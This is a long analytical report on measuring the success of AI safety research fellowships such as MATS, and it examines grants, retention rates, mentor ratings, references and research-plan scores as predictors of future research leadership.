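Dutch research grants are better suited to a near-miss study, because the national funder ranks applicants and funds them strictly in that order. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines the funder's Veni grant, which gives recent PhDs up to €250,000. The paper compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

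| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the funder's midcareer grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the midcareer grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Not counting the Veni itself, narrow winners also collected more than twice as much money as narrow losers from four major grant competitions over the following eight years, a difference of about €180,000. Sociologists call this pattern, in which early success brings more success, the Matthew effect.

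Applicants who narrowly won did not do measurably better research than those who narrowly lost. Publications, citations and h-index all rose gradually with an applicant's rank, and none jumped at the funding line, either before the competition or after it. Something other than their output gave the winners an advantage. Part of it was that more of them applied for the next grant, although the losers were no more likely to have left academia or the country.

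Applying more often explains only about a third of the difference, though. If the narrow losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate of one in four, about 15% would have won a midcareer grant, compared with 26% of the winners. Later reviewers may have been impressed by the first grant, or the winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal, but Bol and colleagues couldn't tell which.

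In their study, the €180,000 gap at the funding line accounts for 40% of the difference in later funding between the best- and worst-ranked applicants. The other 60% arose among applicants on the same side of the line, and some of that probably reflects real differences in ability that reviewers could see.

### Narrow losers at NIH

A second near-miss study seems to contradict the first. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, looked at scientists who applied for an R01 between 1990 and 2005, no more than three years after first applying to NIH. Of these, 561 narrowly won and 623 narrowly missed. The two groups were alike beforehand on all 11 traits that Wang and colleagues checked, including their publications and their institutions' reputation. The winners' R01s averaged $1.3 million over five years.

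Among those who stayed active at NIH, the near-miss group did better. Both groups published about the same number of papers over ten years, but in the first five years 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers ranked in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. By the second five years, the near-miss group had caught up in NIH funding.

But Wang and colleagues estimate that narrowly missing a grant also added 12.6 percentage points to a researcher's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years. If mostly weaker researchers left, those who remained would look better on average even if rejection had improved nobody.

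Wang and colleagues tested this by deleting narrow winners who had few hits and many other papers, until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still did better, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the setback itself had probably improved people.

That test can fail if many winners also leave for unrelated reasons. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 losers, with ten excellent researchers in each group. Only the ten excellent losers stay, because only they feel confident enough to reapply. Twenty winners stay, more or less at random, and two of them are excellent. Removing the ten weakest of those 20 winners leaves ten people, including the two excellent ones. The losers who stayed still look far better, even though rejection did not improve them.

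The replication study *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers more than 100,000 applications to 14 programs at six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding line who later reapplied, those who had been rejected were cited more in the years after the decision than those who had been funded. The difference disappeared when the researchers included everyone near the line, whether or not they had reapplied, which suggests that it came from which applicants reapplied. One of the study's peer reviewers added that the rejected applicants' advantage seemed to come from only one of the six funders, in Austria.

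The Matthew effect held up better, but it was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Among applicants near the funding line, 20% of those funded won a later grant from the same funder, compared with 18% of those not funded. Across all applicants, the difference came mainly from funded people applying again more often, and reviewers did not clearly favour them. Few of these programs have a strict cut-off like the Dutch one, so the comparison near the line is less exact.

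### What the two findings mean for counting grants

The Dutch and NIH findings are compatible because they cover different people and outcomes. Bol and colleagues followed all applicants near the funding cutoff and counted their later funding and professorships. Wang and colleagues counted citations per paper among applicants who stayed in research. A group that loses more of its members can end up with fewer leaders, while those who remain have more citations per paper on average.

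If the Dutch result applies, a fellow with an early grant is more likely to become a research lead than an equally able fellow without one. Years later, a program that counts grants will find that its grant winners did well, and may conclude that the funders chose well, when the money and encouragement were partly responsible. The program may also take credit for success that it only shifted from other applicants to its own fellows. If a fund can afford 50 grants and a fellowship coaches its fellows to win ten more of them, ten other applicants go without.

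The NIH result is a reason not to hold a narrow rejection against a fellow who is still doing research. Such a fellow may be about as promising as one who narrowly won, and is at more risk of giving up. Vincent Traag, who led the replication, advises funders to tell applicants how close they came and to encourage those who narrowly missed to try again, according to the Research on Research Institute's summary, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*. Fellowships could also record how close applicants came, since a list of grants won leaves out a fellow who came 11th when there was money for ten.

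### Where AI safety researchers get grants

Individuals could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund for small grants for AI safety research. The fund, which is now closing, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $43,000. In 2026 EA Funds, the organisation behind it, launched a successor called the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million to start. The new fund accepts applications from individuals and organisations and expects most grants to be under $150,000.

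Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* also funds individuals for things like graduate study, unpaid internships and a few months of independent study. These grants help people enter the field, but winning one isn't usually a sign of research leadership. One recipient, Bryce Cai, used his grant while moving into AI safety and now works at the nonprofit SecureBio. He estimates that the move would have taken several months longer without it, a real but modest benefit.

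Other funders mainly back projects and organisations. AI developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million, and it chose a recent group of grantees from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The directory page *Funding* lists a Schmidt Sciences round that offered up to $5 million for technical research and closed in May 2026. On the platform Manifund, individual "regrantors" each decide how to spend a pool of money. Recent grants listed there range from $5,000 for a seminar to $100,000 for the organisation Lyptus Research.

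Many fellows' first award is an extension of the fellowship. In spring 2024, 50 MATS fellows applied for a four-month extension and 36 (72%) got one. At Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, 70% of extension applicants in one recent cohort received funding for up to six months, according to a listing from Harvard Career Services. Both percentages cover only fellows who applied, not whole cohorts.

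Winning an award that most applicants win can only be weak evidence that someone will lead. Suppose 10% of applicants are future leads and the funder picks all of them. The share of leads among the winners is then 10% divided by the acceptance rate, which comes to 14% if 72% are accepted. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, so under the same assumption at most 27% of winners would be future leads. For the K99, with an average acceptance rate of 20.8%, the maximum would be 48%. These limits apply only to how well an award identifies future leads, and the money could also raise a winner's chances of becoming one.

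Even a selective funder may back many people who never lead research. EA Funds expects most of its new fund's grants to achieve little and a few to succeed enough to make up for the rest. That can be a sensible way to fund new projects, but it makes each grant a weak sign that its holder will succeed.

Grants may also become easier to get. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. If that money arrives, later cohorts will probably win more grants than earlier ones, whether or not they contain more future research leads. In the short run, the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund could make grants harder to get.

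A near-miss study could show how much these grants help, but the field may be too small for one. A study would need roughly 90 people on each side of the funding line to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the Dutch one. For an effect as small as the replication's, it would need about 6,000 on each side, and the Long-Term Future Fund made only 820 grants in total.

### When one funder pays for both

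Coefficient Giving has funded MATS and other training programs, as well as individual careers. In January 2025, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it gave £845,790 to ARENA, which teaches machine learning engineering for AI safety. It had made an earlier grant to ARENA in July 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the grant text.

A funder reasons in a circle if it counts its own grants to fellows as evidence that a fellowship works. Suppose a funder thinks highly of a fellowship and therefore looks favourably on its fellows' applications. Twelve fellows win grants, nine from that funder and three from others. The program reports 12 grants, and the funder takes this as a reason to renew the program's funding. But the funder made its nine grants partly because it already thought highly of the fellowship, and it would have made them even if the fellowship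 had taught its fellows nothing.

To join the MATS extension in spring 2024, fellows had to pass MATS's selection and find their own funding, which generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also funded MATS, so if it had used the extension's 72% acceptance rate to judge the program, it would have been partly judging its own decisions.

Grants from the same funder are still some evidence, because a grant officer has read the proposal and committed money to it, which takes more thought than a compliment. But the funder has already used that judgement once, so these grants shouldn't count as independent support for the program.

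Grants from different funders don't always reflect independent opinions. According to the Coefficient Giving post, most of the money that philanthropists hope to spend is waiting for a tiny number of advisers to find and vet opportunities. Two donors who rely on the same adviser may be acting on one person's view. Training programs sometimes help assess grants too. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving began several weeks of assessing its career grants jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, though Coefficient Giving kept the final decision.

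### Recording what a grant shows

A program can show how grants differ by recording four facts about each one: who awarded it, whose idea it supports, how many people competed for it and what it pays for. In a simple total, each of these three invented fellows would have one grant.

| Fellow | Who awarded it | Whose idea | Competition | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The fellowship's main funder | The mentor's | 36 of 50 accepted | Six months of A's salary |
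| B | A fund with no link to the fellowship | B's own | 12 of 60 accepted | B and two researchers for a year |
| C | A regrantor who already knew C | C's own | No open call | Four months of C's salary |

B's grant is by far the best sign of leadership. People with no stake in the fellowship chose B's idea over most of the others they saw, and trusted B to direct two researchers. Like mentoring, the grant may even be too close to leadership to count as an early sign, since B will be directing them as soon as the work begins. A's grant lets A keep working, but the funder learns little new from it. The value of C's grant as a sign depends on how good one regrantor's judgement is.

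The hardest fact to establish about a grant is whose idea it supports. EA Funds notes that much early-stage funding begins with a funder who has a view of what should exist and then looks for someone to build it. Someone who wins such a grant may be an excellent manager without having shown that they can choose a research question. The program can ask the fellow for the original proposal and check whether the funder had already specified the project.

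The program should record how competitive a grant was in the round in which the fellow applied, because a fund's acceptance rate can change a lot in a year. It should also record unsuccessful applications, so that it can tell fellows who were turned down from those who never applied, and include scores or ranks where the funder will share them.

The lack of a grant is much weaker evidence about future leadership than a grant is. Among scientists who won their first R01 from the National Cancer Institute in 2020 and 2021, only 14.8% had held a K99, and 69% had never held an NIH career award of any kind.

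The problem is probably worse in AI safety, because researchers employed by AI companies or government institutes don't need grants. Coefficient Giving may also turn down promising people who already have equivalent support. The program should enter "not applicable" under grants for fellows with salaried research jobs, because a zero would score them the same as someone every funder had rejected.

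## Staying in AI safety research

The career figure that programs report most is retention, the share of former fellows who still work in the field. Salaried jobs do count towards it. Retention is easy to measure because one survey question or a look at a LinkedIn profile is enough in most cases, and nobody has to read the fellow's research. It is also available within months.

A funder who only wants more people working on AI safety can count retention as a success. Retention is much less useful for predicting who will lead research, because a fellow can stay in the field for decades without leading a team.

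### Where the 80% figures come from

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with 49% in a job or internship in alignment or AI control and 29% doing independent research. Only one respondent (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable. MATS originally published a figure of 7%, but four of the five people it counted had finished the program or answered the survey too late to be included.

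In a later announcement recruiting for the summer 2026 program, MATS staff member Dhan gave a slightly higher figure, writing that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Dhan doesn't explain how MATS calculated this. The newer figure may rest on a fuller count, since MATS said after the 2024 survey that it was separately looking up where each alumnus worked. It may also include more kinds of work, since MATS asked about alignment in the survey and Dhan mentions security.

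In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships and estimated that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. Clay calls this a rough indication because he had no formal definition of AI safety work, extracted the data with AI tools, and classified people by personal judgement. The dataset includes only people who list the fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have moved to another field have less reason to do. It also contains some current fellows, who would inflate the rate if Clay counted them. Clay found it encouraging that the result matched MATS's own figure, but 218 of the profiles belong to MATS fellows, so the two figures partly describe the same people.

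The highest rates come from MATS's 2025 alumni survey, which was voluntary and skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. A table covering 106 of the 123 respondents lists between 83% and 100% of each cohort at an AI safety organisation, or about 95% overall. The accompanying summary gives a range of 50% to more than 80%. The table also lists about 81% of those respondents at a frontier AI company, so at least three quarters of them would have to be in both categories. Some overlap is plausible because these companies have safety teams, but this much suggests a mistake in the table.

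Other programs also publish retention figures when they recruit. Constellation reports in *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, a call for applications, that over 80% of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety roles. Anthropic gives a narrower figure for its four-month fellowship, which more than 200 people have joined since early 2025. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. Total retention must be higher, because others took safety jobs elsewhere, but Anthropic doesn't give a number for them. Anthropic had earlier reported that more than 40% of the first cohort joined the company. The rate also depends on how many people Anthropic wants to hire and how long fellows have had to apply, so a lower rate for later cohorts wouldn't necessarily mean that those fellows were weaker.

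### Alumni who did not reply

If the 72 replies to the 2024 survey came from 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them did not reply. About 56 of the 72 respondents were working on alignment. Retention would be 56/157, or 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and (56 + 85)/157, or 90%, if they had all stayed. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey results are consistent with anything in between. For example, retention would be 57% if non-respondents had stayed at half the rate of respondents.

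The table also shows the same calculation for two other groups. One is the fellows in MATS's spring 2024 extension, whom MATS contacted about five months after it ended. The other is the former PhD students and postdocs of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), for whom the outcome is holding an academic post in 2021.

| Group | People | Outcome known | Stayed, among those known | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
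|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, 2024 survey | about 157 | 72 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| MATS extension, working full-time on AI safety | 36 | 18 | 61% | 31% | 81% |
| EMBL alumni, working in academia | 2,284 | 2,035 | 62% | 55% | 66% |

The EMBL range is much narrower because Lu and colleagues searched for each person by hand on Google instead of relying on replies, and found a current role for 89% of them. A fellowship with a few hundred alumni could do the same, and survey them only about what isn't online. The missing people may still differ from the rest. Lu and colleagues were less likely to find women, and they note that careers outside academia are harder to trace.

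### Why staying predicts so little

Suppose that 80% of the invented cohort of 200 fellows stay in AI safety, and that nobody can become a research lead without staying.

| Invented cohort | Became a lead | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Left | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

A funder who doesn't know whether a fellow stayed would put the chance of leadership at 10%. Learning that the fellow stayed raises it only to 12.5% (20/160), while learning that the fellow left lowers it to zero, so leaving is far more informative than staying. As a proxy for leadership, retention has a sensitivity of 100% but a false positive rate of 78%. Its AUC is 0.61, compared with 0.75 for a paper in the same cohort.

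Under these assumptions, the chance that a fellow who stays will lead is the base rate divided by the retention rate. If 95% of fellows stay, that chance is 10.5%, barely above the base rate of 10%. If only half stay, it is 20%. So the higher a program's retention rate, the less a funder learns about a fellow from the fact that they stayed.

Retention is even less useful for estimating how many leads a cohort will produce. For a cohort of 100, the correction formula from epidemiology gives a margin of error of about 35 percentage points, twice the margin for papers. Each additional fellow who stays would raise the estimated share of leads by 4.5 points, although that fellow may have stayed only because it was a good year for finding a job.

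The supply of jobs probably has a large effect on retention. Almost all the MATS extension fellows who answered a survey about their plans wanted to join an existing safety organisation. Five months after the extension, three of the 18 who replied to the follow-up had no job. MATS attributes this partly to its own career support and partly to there being more interested researchers than safety positions. *Competition and survival in modern academia* (2025), a study of theoretical high-energy physics, describes the same problem on a larger scale in universities, where PhDs and temporary researchers have grown in number much faster than permanent posts. If new funding created many more AI safety jobs, retention could rise to 90% without any more fellows becoming research leads.

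### People who leave and come back

Fellows who leave AI safety research can still become leads if they return. Suppose four of the 20 future leads in the invented cohort are working elsewhere when the program checks, and come back later. Then 16 of the 160 fellows who stayed become leads, as do four of the 40 who left. Both rates are 10%, so in this case retention would not help a funder predict who will become a lead.

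People rarely return to academic biology after leaving it. Lu and colleagues traced 343 former EMBL postdocs who became PIs, and eight (2%) had held a non-academic job between the two positions. At that rate, fewer than one of the 20 leads in the invented cohort would have left and returned.

It could easily be more common in AI safety. Most extension fellows who shared their plans worried about meeting the technical requirements for jobs, including the three to five years of engineering experience they said top AI companies ask for. Someone who lacks that experience has a good reason to spend a few years at an ordinary software company first. One of the 18 people in MATS's follow-up seems to have been doing this, since MATS recorded them as building skills in industry outside AI safety.

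Fellows who work at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams are another group that is hard to classify. Clay estimated that about 30 of the fellows in the dataset, or 4.5%, were in this group. Some funders would count them as having left safety research, or as a worse outcome, but they may find it easier to return than people who have left AI altogether. Programs should therefore follow up with people who leave as well as those who stay, and record why they left.

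### How long scientists stay

The AI safety figures cover only the first few years after a fellowship, and retention in science drops substantially in later years. In *Quantifying attrition in science*, Kwiek and Szymula (2024) followed 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010, all with at least two papers. They treated scientists as having left in the year after their last publication. The table combines their figures for men and women.

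| Years since first publication | Still publishing, 2000 cohort | Still publishing, 2010 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 77% |
| 5 | 70% | 64% |
| 9 | 55% | 42% |

MATS's 80% covers alumni who were about one to four years out, so it is roughly comparable to the three-year figures for science. But the definitions are quite different: a researcher who joins a company and stops publishing has left science by Kwiek and Szymula's measure, but would still count as working in AI safety by MATS's. Many of the scientists who leave early are also PhD students who finish or give up, while most AI safety fellows are at a different stage. These figures are therefore not a basis for forecasting how many MATS alumni will remain after nine years, but they are a reason not to assume it will be 80%.

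Staying becomes a better sign of leadership as more people leave. If 42% of the invented cohort remained after nine years and all the leads were among them, 24% of those remaining would be leads. By then, however, the program could count most of its research leads directly.

*Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) found that careers in astronomy, ecology and robotics have also become much shorter. Half of the researchers who entered these fields in the 1960s had left after 35 years, but by the 2010s half left within only five years. Robotics, the closest of the three fields to AI, accounts for 17,646 of the more than 100,000 scientists in the data, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams*.

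### Staying without leading

Milojević and colleagues also found that the share of researchers who spent their whole careers as supporting authors, never leading a publication, rose from 25% to 60% over the same period. Walsh, one of the study's researchers, told Georgia Tech that career systems built around PIs and graduate students have no proper place for these people, even though large teams depend on them. AI safety teams presumably need such specialists too, and a fellowship that trains good ones is useful even if none of them ever leads.

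The 60% includes people who left after a year or two, so it doesn't show how many long-serving researchers never lead. Leading a paper is also a lower bar than leading a team. The EMBL data are more direct. Of the 1,263 alumni who worked in academia in 2021, 636 were PIs, about half. Another 383 had other research, teaching or technical posts, and 244 were postdocs, some of whom may since have become PIs. EMBL is a leading research institute, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

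Early papers are not much help in predicting who will stay. Milojević and colleagues found that people who published more in their early years tended to last longer, but neither early output nor early citations reliably predicted career length. According to Georgia Tech, the link with early papers held for lead authors, but nothing seemed to predict how long supporting scientists would last.

### More useful questions to ask alumni

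A program that already contacts its alumni can learn much more by asking what they do as well as whether they are still in the field, starting with how much of their time goes to AI safety. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was a postdoc on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. A yes-or-no question would group that person with either full-time researchers or people who had left. In the follow-up of extension fellows, 61% worked on AI safety full-time and another 22% did some safety-related work, so the share still in the field could be reported as either 61% or 83%.

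An alumnus's role predicts leadership better than their hours do. *Task specialization across research careers*, which used data on about 200,000 authors, offers some evidence from science that people in leading roles early in their careers are more likely to stay. Asking who chose the alumnus's current research question would also help predict leadership. Suppose 40 of the 160 fellows who stayed in the invented cohort choose their own questions, and 12 of those 40 become leads. Their chance of leading is 30%, compared with 7% for the other 120.

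Independent researchers should be considered separately. They made up 29% of respondents to the 2024 survey and a third of those in the extension follow-up. Most presumably choose their own questions, but some may be working alone because they couldn't find a job. Most of the extension fellows who were considering independent research worried about its stability. Asking how the work is funded, and for how long, would help distinguish someone building a research agenda from someone between jobs. About 11% of the people in Clay's dataset had gone on to another fellowship. They should also be considered separately, because they are still in the field but also still in training.

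Seniority is harder to judge from a job title. Lu and colleagues searched for words such as "senior", "head" and "manager" in the job titles of 766 EMBL alumni who worked outside academia, and found them in 453 (59%). Among those who had left EMBL in the previous five years, the figure was still 45%. Many senior scientists manage nobody, so a program that counted these titles would count far too many people as research leads. The number of people whose research an alumnus directs is a better measure, and an alumnus can report it in one line.

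## Mentor ratings, references and research plans

A program can't learn how many people an alumnus directs until years after the fellowship. Mentors and reviewers judge fellows during the fellowship, so their opinions are the earliest proxies a funder can get. Mentors and reviewers could also notice qualities that a publication list doesn't show, such as whether a fellow recognizes when a project has stopped making sense.

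MATS also uses these judgments to decide who gets an extension. A fellow with a good rating is therefore more likely to get extra time to write papers and meet colleagues, and may do better partly because of the rating.

### Why most ratings are high

*MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that when mentors rated how keen they were for each fellow to continue their research, they gave 94% of fellows at least 7 out of 10. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports an average of 8.1 on a similar question for the next cohort. A high rating that nearly every fellow receives can't distinguish future leads from the others.

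Some of this praise is probably deserved, since MATS accepted only about 15% of applicants that summer. But mentors had also helped choose these fellows and knew that a low score could keep a fellow from getting an extension.

A mentor may know a fellow's results well but not how the fellow got them. MATS noted in 2023 that mentors often had only an hour or two a week to discuss technical work, and about half of fellows said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of the project. Fellows also had a reason to hide problems from the person evaluating them, so MATS kept its coaching staff separate from anyone who evaluated fellows.

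### Four scores that mostly move together

The most direct evidence about AI safety fellows is a collection of 31 analyses of MATS records, which MATS's May 2026 overview summarises. It covers applications, mentor ratings, research plans and alumni papers, including counts of papers by cohort. The collection is unsigned and is on a website other than MATS's own, so a funder should ask MATS to confirm the figures before relying on them. MATS's own reports from 2023 and 2024 do describe mentor ratings, graded research plans and a coding test. Some of the collection's written summaries contradict the tables beside them, and it is safer to rely on the tables.

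| Cohort | Mean rating out of 10 | Fellows rated 8 or more | Variance in the four scores explained by one factor | Variance in ratings explained by application features | Correlation of coding test with rating | Correlation of research plan with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 7.20 | 22% | 62% | – | – | – |
| 7.0 | 7.34 | 33% | 60% | 8% | −0.11 | 0.23 |
| 8.0 | 7.16 | 25% | 66% | 34% | −0.18 | 0.11 |
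| 9.0 | 7.52 | 40% | 69% | 26% | +0.02 | 0.06 |

Each rating is the average of four scores, for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* describes average ratings as remarkably stable, but the share of fellows rated 8 or more rose from 25% in cohort 8.0 to 40% in cohort 9.0, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. The later fellows weren't necessarily better, because mentors rate their own fellows and the group of mentors changes between cohorts. A few generous new mentors could produce the same rise, so funders shouldn't use average ratings to compare cohorts.

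In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, the single combination of the four scores that best captures the differences between fellows explained 60% to 69% of the variance. It would explain 25% if the scores were unrelated and 100% if they always moved together. The result corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of scores.

MATS calls this a halo effect: a mentor who thinks well of a fellow rates them higher on everything. Good fellows may also be better at all four things. The data can't separate these explanations if the same mentor gives all four scores. A second combination explained another 21% to 23% (10% to 15% according to the summary), so the scores may contain one more real distinction. None of the four scores measures how well a fellow chooses research questions or directs other people.

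### What goes with a high rating

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tries to predict mentors' ratings from what MATS knew about fellows before they started. The features included education, coding score and technical background. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, they also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. Together, the features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings in the three cohorts, although the summary gives a figure of less than 25%.

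Even these percentages are probably too high, because a model with many features and few fellows will fit some of the noise. The analysis seems to have used five features for cohort 7.0 and nine for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, with between 55 and 67 fellows in each. If so, random numbers would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% on average in the three cohorts, in that order. After the standard correction, the features explain nothing in cohort 7.0, about 23% in cohort 8.0 and about 12% in cohort 9.0. Applications therefore seem to contain only a little information about who will impress a mentor. MATS mentions research independence as one score that looked meaningful in both later cohorts. This is mildly encouraging, because independence is closer to leadership than coding is.

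MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that coding test scores predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, though this is partly circular because the scores were used in selection. Among fellows, the correlation between test scores and ratings ranged from −0.18 to +0.02. Combining the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14, so the test is at best slightly useful for telling fellows apart.

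MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The evidence doesn't quite justify that because of range restriction, since the test might still screen out applicants who would have struggled. The individual scores may also reflect a trade-off in admissions. The test's correlation with commitment to the mission was −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts, while its correlation with research execution was close to zero in all of them. We would expect this pattern if weaker coders got in because they cared more about AI safety.

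### Referees who have worked with the person

References come from people who knew the fellow before the program. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in cohort 9.0. The 32 with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average mentor rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the other 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the rest. A model that included the reviewers' scores explained 18.3% of the variance in ratings, and adding whether a fellow had a referee from a safety organisation did not increase that.

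That analysis recorded where the referees worked but not what they thought of the applicant. Research on doctoral students suggests that referees' opinions are more useful. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) followed 280 students who entered a biomedical program at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Each had three referees, usually former research supervisors, who rated them on a five-step scale from "below average" to "exceptional".

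The 78 students with the best ratings went on to average 1.92 first-author papers, compared with 1.13 for the 38 with the weakest. Standardised test scores, grades and months of research experience did not differ between the most and least productive students. Interview scores did not either, even though each student had about five half-hour interviews with faculty. Hall and colleagues suggest that half an hour may be too short to tell good applicants apart, while referees have watched the person work for much longer. A fellowship mentor is in a similar position.

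The referees' ratings were far from decisive, though. The averages and spreads in the paper imply that a student with three or more first-author papers would have a higher rating than one with only middle-author papers about 70% of the time. The ratings didn't predict who finished the PhD or how long it took. The study included only admitted students, which may have hidden a real effect of test scores or interviews. But this should have weakened the link between referees' ratings and publications too, and that link was still visible.

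Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, studied longer-term outcomes using 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD program. As at MATS, the ratings were generous, with more than half placing the applicant in the top 5% of the referee's comparison group. Referees often disagreed widely about the same person, but their opinions were somewhat related to applicants' careers five or six years later. Among 2,456 applicants, 52 became assistant professors in a top-ten economics department. Each standard deviation increase in a score based on referees' ratings and letters was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of such a job, equivalent to a chance of about 4% instead of 2%.

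When Bai and colleagues compared people who had attended similarly ranked PhD programs, the link with letters weakened to about 1.4 times the odds, and the link with test scores was no longer clear. Hiring committees don't see PhD applications, so they can't simply have been rewarding the old letters. However, the researchers built the score by giving most weight to whatever best predicted admission, including the length and wording of letters, so a plain average of ratings might predict less well. Also, an assistant professor of economics may not direct anyone's research.

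Referees who wrote for at least two applicants distinguished more sharply between strong and weak applicants than those who wrote for only one. Having several people to compare may help, but these referees were also more prominent economists, so they may have been better judges anyway. Many MATS mentors have only one or two fellows to compare per cohort. A program could ask them to compare each fellow with everyone they have supervised, and record how many people that is.

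### Research plans and disagreement between experts

A research plan looks like a better guide to leadership than a coding test, because writing a plan means choosing a question and defending it. For the 2023 plans, fellows described a risk from AI, explained how their research could reduce it and set out a project. One staff member and seven alumni then graded the plans.

But plan scores barely tracked mentor ratings or later papers. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* gives correlations with mentor ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, and even the first has a margin of error of about 0.23. Correlations with later papers ranged from −0.04 to +0.08, which the summary describes as "generally positive". A good plan helps a fellow get an extension, which gives them more time to write papers, so some positive link would be unsurprising even if the reviewers had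 no insight. Cohort 9.0 had little time to publish, but the older cohorts show no clear link either.

Plans may not matter much for research that changes direction every few weeks. Reviewers may also be unable to agree on which plans are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether reviewers agree, using ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. The researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals for safety research, in sets of three that addressed the same question. Four researchers scored each set separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

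| Judgments compared | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, before discussion | 59% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs chosen for the final test | 77% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Discussion alone did not increase agreement. Only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion were clearly better than chance, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. The 77% therefore describes clear cases, but a program that has to grade every fellow's plan must also judge the unclear ones.

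If we take the 53% at face value, two raters' scores correlate at only about 0.09. We would have to average the scores of about ten such raters before real differences between proposals accounted for half the variation in the averages.

Plans written by fellows may be easier to judge than these proposals, which all came from one AI system and had passed several rounds of filtering. The raters also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, as calculated by a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE*. More time might have prevented the 17% of disagreements that arose because someone had misread the text. It would probably have been less likely to prevent the 23% that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% in which researchers valued importance, novelty and practicality differently.

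Agreement is low outside AI safety too. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared AI-written proposals with ones based on published papers. All three gave the same verdict on only 5% to 12% of the pairs. If each had picked at random among three options (either proposal or a tie), they would have agreed about 11% of the time.

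If experts disagree this much about which research is promising, a single reviewer's score for a fellow's plan should carry very little weight. These results don't show that mentor ratings are equally noisy, because a mentor who has worked with a fellow for 12 weeks knows much more about them than a stranger reading their plan.

### Nothing yet about leadership

The latest outcome in the MATS analyses is whether fellows published papers. For each of four cohorts, MATS built a model to predict from fellows' applications who would publish afterwards. The AUCs were between 0.72 and 0.78, but MATS measured them on the same fellows it had used to build the models, and the cohorts had only 21 to 87 fellows. In cohort 9.0, 13 of 87 fellows had a paper, and the model's AUC was 0.75. By a rough calculation, a model built on nine random numbers per fellow would score about the same on that cohort.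 MATS expects lower AUCs for new fellows, and the models may have no predictive value.

None of these analyses compares mentor ratings with what fellows did later. MATS could start making that comparison now, since it has ratings and papers for the same people, although papers are only a proxy for research leadership. A proper test requires data on which fellows became research leads, and for most cohorts it is too early to tell.

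### Ratings that someone can check later

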